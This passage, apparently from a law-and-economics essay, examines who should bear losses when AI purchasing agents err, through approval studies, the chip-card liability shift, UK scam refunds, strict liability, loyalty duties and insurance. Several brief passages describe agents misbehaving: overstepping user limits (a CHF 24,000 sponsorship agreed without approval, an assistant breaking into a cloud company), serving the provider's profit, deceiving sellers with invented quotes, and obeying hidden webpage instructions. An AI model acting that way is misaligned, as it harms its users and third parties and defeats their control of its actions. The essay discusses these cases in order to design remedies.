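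The party that could prevent the loss at the lowest cost therefore depends on the mistake. It may be the user if the instructions were vague, the provider if the software added a zero, or the seller if the order was plainly out of character. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes a similar division, making providers responsible for agents that exceed their instructions, platforms for careless login security, and account holders for knowingly overriding required warnings.

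Dividing responsibility by the type of mistake also makes it less likely that one party has no reason to take care. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a party that bears none of the loss will invest too little in preventing it. In its example, a human supervisor who approves an agent's last step is exposed to liability for an error, but the designer of the faulty memory system that caused it is not. Pommey (2026) shows that the division of penalties among the people responsible for an accident matters when some of them cannot pay, although standard theory treats the division as irrelevant.

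### What human approval catches

Reviewing large orders helps only if the reviewer notices mistakes. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approved 97% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests were probably harmless. But in an experiment that included one request to run a clearly dangerous command in each session, only 13.6% of the 1,053 paid professional testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

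These testers had less to lose than a retailer reviewing its own orders, because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic also published the figures to explain why it was replacing most of these requests with an automatic check.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) found a higher rate in a smaller study, in which 36 people used a coding agent to complete programming tasks. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

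In the retailer's case, a $400 review pays for itself only if it catches at least 31% of mistakes. A reviewer who catches 39% saves about $511 a month, but one who catches 13.6% saves only $176. At the lower rate, even a retailer that bears the whole loss would do better to cancel the review.

Asking people to approve more actions can make them less careful. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of problems with agents that work on users' files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of approval requests in a session. In 31, the approval request did not make clear what the agent was about to do.

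A clearer display may not be enough either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new design that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

Specific warnings seem more promising. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people readily noticed a fault when an automatic check failed, but the effect on their later work was short-lived. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when they had done a task with correct code in between. The samples are small, but the results suggest that an employee who sees "this is ten times your usual order" is more useful than one who clicks through 50 orders a day.

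Asking for approval can benefit a provider even if it prevents few mistakes, because it moves the loss to the user.

### The chip-card liability shift

The model predicts that people will take more precautions when a loss moves to them. A 2015 change to the rules for American payment cards tested this on a large scale.

Criminals used to copy the data on a card's magnetic stripe onto a fake card. Chip cards make this much harder because the chip creates a new code for each payment, but this protection works only if the shop has a terminal that can read the chip. Card issuers generally bore the loss from counterfeit cards, so a shop that bought a new terminal would mostly have been saving the issuers money.

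In 2011 and 2012, the card networks announced that from 1 October 2015 the shop would bear the loss if the issuer had supplied a chip card and the shop had no terminal for it. The issuer would still bear the loss if both had adopted chips, or if neither had. A shop could therefore avoid the new liability by buying a chip terminal.

Shops bought terminals quickly. Visa counted 392,000 merchant locations that accepted chip cards in September 2015 and more than 3.7 million in June 2019 (Visa, 2019). One year after the change, it counted 1.46 million businesses (Visa, 2016). Chip payments rose from 3.2% of the value of in-person card payments in 2015 to 26.4% in 2016 (Federal Reserve, 2018). By 2022, the share was nearly 90% for credit cards and ordinary debit cards, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City.

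The timing is good evidence that liability changed shops' conduct. American shops had been able to adopt chips for years, but most did so only shortly before or after the loss became theirs. In 2015, chips accounted for 97% of in-person card payments in Europe and only 2% in the United States, according to a separate Federal Reserve report. Some American shops would have bought terminals anyway, especially as issuers were sending out chip cards at the same time.

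The effect on fraud is less clear. Visa reported that by March 2019, the value of counterfeit fraud had fallen 87% at merchants that had completed the upgrade and 62% at all merchants. Figures for debit cards over a longer period are less impressive. The table shows counterfeit fraud per $10,000 of in-person payments, excluding prepaid cards. It combines data from the Kansas City Fed and from its economist Hayashi's *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates* (2026).

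| Debit card network | 2015 | 2017 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa, Mastercard and similar networks | $9.00 | $6.60 | $9.10 | $8.00 |
| Star, Pulse and similar networks | $3.20 | $4.40 | $1.70 | $2.20 |

Visa's figures include credit cards and stop in 2019, so the two sets of results do not directly contradict each other. One possible reason for the rise after 2017 is that criminals make fake cards with deliberately damaged chips, which cause the terminal to read the magnetic stripe instead. Issuers are generally liable for fraud in these payments, so shops have little financial reason to refuse a damaged card.

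Some criminals may also have moved online, where card chips do not prevent fraud. Between 2015 and 2016, in-person card fraud fell from $3.7 billion to $2.9 billion, while remote fraud rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion. But people were also shopping online more, which may explain part of the rise. *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) found that the rate of remote debit card fraud rose gradually over the decade, without the sudden jump that many other countries saw after they adopted chips.

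The 2015 shift changed who paid for fraud. On Visa, Mastercard and similar networks, merchants lost $7.90 per $10,000 of in-person debit payments to fraud in 2021, issuers lost $4.30, and cardholders lost $2.50. Cardholders' losses had risen by 80 cents by 2023. The shift had not made them liable for anything new, and Hayashi does not know why their losses rose.

Wagman suggests the chip-card shift as a model for AI agents. That shift worked well on shops partly because the precaution was a single machine that anyone could see on the counter. The nearest equivalent for an agent is a spending limit enforced by software, and a card network could make whoever failed to install one bear the loss when an agent overspends. No such safeguard exists against an agent buying the wrong filter while staying within its limit. Wagman also doubts that the companies writing the standards for agent payments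 will settle who is liable, because each would prefer the loss to fall on someone else.

### The case for relying on existing incentives

Herbosch (2025) is more optimistic in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*. He thinks today's agents resemble ordinary products more than many lawyers assume, and that existing law needs to be adjusted rather than replaced. In his view, developers are usually best placed to reduce the risks, but users should be responsible to the extent that they can understand those risks. If businesses know how well different agents perform, they will buy the better ones, and developers will have to compete on safety.

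Leaving a loss with a business that could have prevented it also saves legal costs, because no one needs a lawyer when a retailer pays for its own agent's mistake. Shavell cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive.

Reputation can make a company careful even when the law does not. Under its terms, the purchasing service that bears only 10% of the loss from a wrong order has $6,480 at stake. If the mistake would also drive away a customer worth $30,000 in future profit, the total is $36,480. Reviewing large orders then saves the service $547 a month, so it will pay the $400 for the reviews.

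A seller has similar reasons not to enforce every mistaken order. If the seller makes $8 on each unit, holding the retailer to the extra 3,600 units earns the seller $28,800, while the retailer's usual order of 400 units a month earns it $3,200 a month. If the goods are still in the warehouse and the seller expects the retailer to stay for more than nine months, the seller may do better to cancel the surplus and keep the customer.

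But reputation depends on customers noticing what went wrong, and the participants in Project Deal did not notice when a weaker model got them worse prices. A provider whose agents overpay may therefore keep its customers and its reputation.

Herbosch also worries that too much liability would discourage useful products, because developers do not receive all the benefits of their work. For example, a mistake by one self-driving car can help make later cars safer for everyone. This argument is less persuasive for a shopping agent, because most of the benefit goes to the user, who saves time, and the provider, who charges for it.

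He does not think market incentives are enough to protect people who never chose to deal with an agent, because they cannot shop around for a safer one. He would therefore let them claim from both the developer and the deployer. But he mentions only briefly that tort law often excludes purely financial losses. The nine suppliers whose stock an agent reserved and then released had only financial losses, so under the economic loss rule they would probably recover nothing from either company.

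## Which changes would place the losses better?

Lawmakers, regulators and scholars have proposed changes to these rules, but most would help the agent's own user more than the stranger.

### Strict liability

IMDA's working group considered strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, for the case in which Alice's assistant broke into a cloud company. In one version, the cloud company could claim against the model developer, the provider or the deployer. Whichever one paid could then recover part of the loss from the others, based on how much control each had. In another version, the law would name one company to pay first.

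Members who favoured strict liability didn't want victims to have to find a fault in code and training data they cannot see. They also expected it to make providers limit what their agents can do. Other members feared open-ended liability, as Cardozo did when he considered careless audits. The law has mostly imposed strict liability on dangerous activities and defective products, whose scope is fairly clear, but an agent's mistake can spread from one business to the next.

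The critics also raised moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else pays. This concern is valid for the agent's user, since a retailer using an agent would stop reviewing large orders if it could always recover its whole loss.

Some members also made a less convincing objection, that strict liability treats companies that test their agents like companies that don't. Both would pay after a mistake, but the company that tested would make fewer, so testing would still save it money.

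The group's middle options included a cap on the amount, which could keep both sides careful. Suppose the provider that serves 1,000 retailers can spend $200,000 a month on software that holds unusually large orders, cutting each retailer's monthly risk of a mistake from 2% to 0.5%. Suppose also that a statute makes the provider pay the first $20,000 of each loss, whatever its contract says. The software then saves the provider $300,000 a month, which is more than the $200,000 it costs. If the provider does nothing, each retailer still bears $44,800 of a mistake, and a $400 review still saves it $672 a month.

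Choosing the cap is the hard part. A cap of $20,000 suits these invented numbers, but lawmakers would not know the real risks, and one cap would have to cover agents that buy anything from mugs to machines.

A limit could instead depend on how many steps separate the victim from the agent. With a limit of one step, a seller left with surplus stock could claim but the other buyer could not. A limit of two steps would let the other buyer claim its $5,000, but not the next customer to find the shelves empty. Either cutoff is about as arbitrary as the five-mile radius in the California gas leak case.

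Strict liability could also be limited to high-risk uses or to consumer cases. The European Parliament called for strict liability for high-risk AI in 2020, but a rule limited to high-risk uses would probably leave out shopping. Limiting it to consumer cases is the better option, because a retailer can negotiate its contract and check its agent's orders far more easily than a shopper can. That rule would have to apply to providers, because a consumer who uses an agent is also its deployer, and strict liability for deployers would make Alice pay for the break-in. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) also warns that strict liability may be disproportionate for users without expertise.

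### Presumptions and the EU's abandoned directive

A milder reform keeps the requirement of fault but makes the claim easier to prove. The European Commission proposed this in its AI Liability Directive in September 2022. Under the proposal, a court could order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system if the claim was plausible. Once the claimant had proved fault and the other parts of the claim, the court would also presume that the fault had led to what the AI did, though the defendant could try to disprove that link. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would apply only if causation would otherwise be excessively difficult for the claimant to prove.

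Suppose the other buyer shows that the provider skipped an obvious test of its purchasing agent. In France, the presumption would have linked the skipped test to the order for 4,000 units, but the buyer would still have had to prove that the order caused its $5,000 loss. In Germany, the presumption would not have helped, because carelessness that causes only financial loss is not normally a wrong there. The retailer could not have used the directive in its contract claim against the provider, because the directive covered only claims outside contract.

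The Commission announced in February 2025 that it expected to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. Shortly before, at a summit in Paris, the US vice-president, JD Vance, had criticised European regulation of AI. According to Verfassungsblog, this may have influenced the decision, but the proposal's prospects were already poor. The European Parliament was also divided. Its internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary, while its legal affairs committee was still planning a vote, according to the Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The formal notice of withdrawal appeared on 6 October 2025, as EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) records.

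The directive had few committed supporters partly because it did little for businesses. It left each country to define fault and duties of care, so a company would still have needed a local lawyer in every market. Verfassungsblog concludes that victims lost more than businesses did when the Commission dropped it.

IMDA's group suggested presumptions again in 2026, along with duties to keep records. A presumption against a company that failed to keep a log seems fair, because the company could have avoided the presumption by keeping one. A general presumption is riskier because often nobody can explain why a model did what it did, so even a careful provider might be unable to disprove the presumed connection. The rule would then work much like strict liability.

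### A fixed split

Britain already has a fixed rule for dividing one kind of purely financial loss, the money people lose when a fraudster persuades them to send a bank transfer (an authorised push payment, or APP, scam). Before October 2024, many banks followed a voluntary code instead. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) reports that banks that had signed the code repaid 68% of their customers' losses in 2023, while the others repaid 17%.

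A scam victim's bank must now repay up to £85,000, normally within five business days, and the bank that received the money bears half. The victim's bank may deduct up to £100. It may refuse to repay a customer who was not careful enough, for instance by ignoring its warnings, unless the customer was vulnerable in a way that affected their ability to avoid the scam.

The receiving bank's half was the biggest change. These banks had generally paid nothing, although they held the accounts that fraudsters used.

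In the scheme's first year, the monthly value of these scams was about 21% lower than in 2023, equivalent to a fall of £73 million a year. Banks with the worst records improved most, as one would expect if the liability caused the change. The share of all losses that victims got back rose from 54% to 65%. It was 97% for claims within the scheme, according to Britain's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), which runs it.

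The scheme's costs are closer to its benefits than those results suggest. Payment firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Frontier Economics also estimated the effect of scams that victims had not yet reported, and of a rise in international scams, which the scheme does not cover. If the scheme caused most of that rise, the net result lies between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. The rules changed for every firm at once, so there was no control group, and Frontier thinks fraud would have grown without the new rules.

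The regulator saw no evidence that the scheme had made customers significantly less careful, according to A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026). In the first 18 months, payment firms rejected only 3% of claims on the grounds that the customer had taken too little care (PSR (2026)). But only 24% of consumers knew about the policy, so most could not have become less careful because of it. The effect might be larger if a provider advertised refunds for its agent's mistakes.

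The wrong water filter falls outside the scheme, which excludes disputes about the quality, delivery or terms of goods. A similar rule for agents could make the provider refund any purchase that broke a recorded instruction. If the payment company had let through an order above a signed spending limit, it could bear half the loss. Making the shop share the loss would achieve little, because it described the filter correctly. The £100 deduction would also have to be much smaller, because it exceeds the whole $55 claim.

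Buyers who change their minds would cause more trouble than careless ones. A scam victim gets nothing for the money, but the filter's buyer has a filter and might blame the agent for their own choice. The rule would need to require that the buyer gave a clear instruction and returned the goods, much like the conditions American Express attaches to its promised protection. It would also need to cover every way an agent can pay, or purchases might move to stablecoins, just as some scams moved abroad.

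The regulator's next formal consultation is due in December 2026, according to the PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026). The scheme protects a consumer whom a fraudster deceives into authorising a payment, which leaves a gap for agents. If hidden text on a website deceives a consumer's agent, the consumer may not have authorised a specific payment or been deceived at all.

### A duty of loyalty

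None of these reforms deals well with an agent that picks a $450 offer over a $425 one because the agent's provider earns more from the sale. The user cannot see the conflict of interest and may have no error to prove. Wagman therefore proposes a duty of loyalty, modelled on the disclosure and best-interest rules for financial advisers.

On 29 June 2026, US Senator Mark Warner of Virginia released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act, which would require large platforms' own agents to be loyal to their users. It would also require platforms with at least 50 million American customers or subscribers to build an interface for outside agents, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents* (2026). The interface requirement would reverse the kind of exclusion Amazon sought against Perplexity.

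A loyalty duty needs a remedy that works for small sums. Few users would sue over $25, and proving that the cheaper offer was just as good could require an expert. Under fiduciary law, a disloyal fiduciary must normally hand over the profit from the disloyalty. If the provider earned a secret $10 commission on the $450 sale, it would owe the $10 whether or not the user could prove a loss. A regulator could collect such sums for a million users at once.

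A duty of loyalty would not help with honest mistakes, such as applying the wrong filter. It also would not protect sellers, because an agent that invents rival quotes to get its user a lower price is being loyal to that user. The duty would therefore have to come with a duty of honesty towards sellers.

Europe has approached the same problem through consumer law. In 2025 the European Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, published model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts. The rules are meant to preserve consumers' protection when software makes the contract, let consumers control the criteria the assistant uses, and make suppliers disclose conflicts of interest. They are not binding unless a legislature adopts them. Christoph Busch, one of the scholars behind the project, has urged the EU to cover AI agents in its next consumer statute, as Tamim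 (2025) reports in *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI*.

The European Commission published its proposal for a *Digital Fairness Act* on 11 November 2026. The act would replace the EU's existing directive on unfair commercial practices. It also addresses AI agents that act for people, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the act would protect consumers well where such agents are involved.

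Article 10 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. Fake instructions hidden in a product page may steer an AI agent without deceiving any human reader. To apply the ban, a court would have to decide that distorting the agent's choice distorts its user's behaviour. That reading is sensible, but others are possible. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for some infringements, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force, but Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions.

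### Logs, limits and registers

In March 2026, the New York Times reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. He could not pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

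Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, uses this case to argue that courts should rely mainly on the log of exchanges between user and agent. The log would show whether Heyneman ever approved a sponsorship as a way to reach his goal or the agent chose it without asking him. Yao would also hold developers to a "Reasonable Agent" standard, which would require their agents to check actions against the user's limits, disclose uncertainty, confirm important steps and keep records that a court can use.

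If that standard were a rule of negligence, the economic loss rule could bar claims under it, because a user like Heyneman normally has a contract with the provider. A legislature could avoid the problem by making the four duties part of every consumer contract. It would also have to give users access to the logs, since a provider has little reason to volunteer evidence of its own fault. That access carries a risk because the logs may record a user's budget, and Zhu and colleagues found that sellers' agents raised their prices once they had that information.

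A simpler change would be to require a spending limit. The market access rule already makes American brokers use software to block oversized orders, and a law could make providers build a similar limit into purchasing agents and switch it on by default. But the limit would block some purchases that users want, and users who tire of this may set it so high that it no longer protects them.

Warner also wants a federal registry of trusted agents, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. A registry could help claimants find deployers. If claimants could trace half of deployers instead of a quarter, each deployer would expect to pay for half the losses it causes. In the earlier example, that is enough to make reviewing large orders worthwhile. But dishonest deployers won't register unless marketplaces turn unregistered agents away, and a marketplace could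 use that power to keep out competitors' agents.

### Insurance

An insurer that pays for an agent's mistakes has a reason to demand supervision. If the insurer bases its prices on risk, the retailer's $400 review lowers the monthly premium by $972.

This works only if the insurer can tell which retailers review their orders. It can easily check that a software limit or a log exists, but not that an employee pays attention. A deductible avoids this problem. If the retailer bears the first $30,000 of each loss, the review saves it $450 a month even if the premium never changes.

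A company with too few assets to pay a court judgment has less reason to insure against claims, but lawmakers could make insurance compulsory, as they do for drivers. That would give victims someone to collect from, but it would also let insurers decide which small firms may use agents.

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes a business's general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. This changes very little for the retailer, because general liability policies pay claims by other people, mainly for injuries and damaged property, and never covered the cost of a business's own bad purchase.

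Exclusions in professional liability policies matter more, because those policies do cover clients' financial losses. The American insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an exclusion that would remove coverage from these policies for claims arising from almost any use of AI. Accountants whose policies had that exclusion would have to pay a client's penalty themselves if their AI agent filed the client's tax return late.

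The other buyer probably has no insurance cover either, because standard business interruption policies usually require physical damage to property, and the mistaken order caused none. This weakens Farnsworth's reply to people in the buyer's position that they could often rely on such insurance.

Some insurers sell cover for AI errors. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy with underwriters at Lloyd's of London for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. This kind of cover suits a chatbot that starts giving one wrong answer in ten. It suits the retailer less well, because an agent that gets 999 orders right and makes the thousandth ten times too large is still 99.9% accurate, which may not count as underperformance.

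Correlated mistakes are the main obstacle to cheap insurance. In the earlier example, 1,000 retailers each had a 1% chance per year of losing $64,800, an average of $648 each. If the mistakes are independent, an insurer that can pay 20 claims a year will almost always have enough money. But if one fault in a shared model hits every retailer at once, the insurer needs $64.8 million. If keeping that capital available costs 8% a year, that comes to $5,184 per retailer.

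| | Independent mistakes | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per retailer | $648 | $648 |
| Capital needed beyond premiums | about $0.6 million | about $64 million |
| Cost of that capital per retailer | about $50 | about $5,100 |
| Break-even premium | about $700 | about $5,800 |

Few retailers would pay $5,800 to cover an average loss of $648. An insurer could limit its total payout for any one model, but that would leave retailers exposed in the worst year. It could also spread its customers across several models, but this fails if most businesses choose the same one. Governments have supported insurance against terrorism for similar reasons. Similar support here would make taxpayers bear part of the risk that providers create.

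Wagman argues that insurers will offer coverage once the law settles who is liable, because they can price a risk that clearly belongs to somebody. Coverage should help with ordinary mistakes, but it would not make a shared fault less expensive.

### Effects on the economic loss rule

Most of these proposals would leave the rule as it is.

| Proposal | Effect on the economic loss rule |
|---|---|
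| Strict liability modelled on product liability | None, because such laws exclude pure economic loss |
| Strict liability that expressly covers financial loss | Overrides it, within any cap |
| Presumptions about causation | None |
| Fixed split of consumers' losses | Avoids it for the payments covered |
| Duty of loyalty | None, because the rule does not normally bar claims for disloyalty |
| Logs, spending limits and registers | None |
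| Insurance | None |

Only the second would help the other buyer much. A bill in the US House of Representatives, the CLAIM Act, might be a step toward that. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts proposed it in October 2026 to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes it as draft legislation. It would help the other buyer only if it allowed claims for purely financial harm. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

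A narrower exception would fit the reasons for the rule better. A statute could let a stranger claim from a deployer that had no working spending limit, if logs showed that the stranger tried to buy the goods, found them gone because of the mistaken order and bought replacements. The New Jersey court in *People Express* also required that the defendant could have identified the victims in advance. Logs created afterwards cannot meet that condition, so the statute would have to drop it and cap liability instead.

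Even then, recovering the $5,000 would cost another $5,000 if legal costs match the damages, as Shavell's estimates suggest. That is more than the $2,000 social loss in the earlier example. The exception would make more sense where deployers bear none of the loss. But the nine suppliers whose stock an agent reserved and released could charge a deposit, which is a cheaper remedy.
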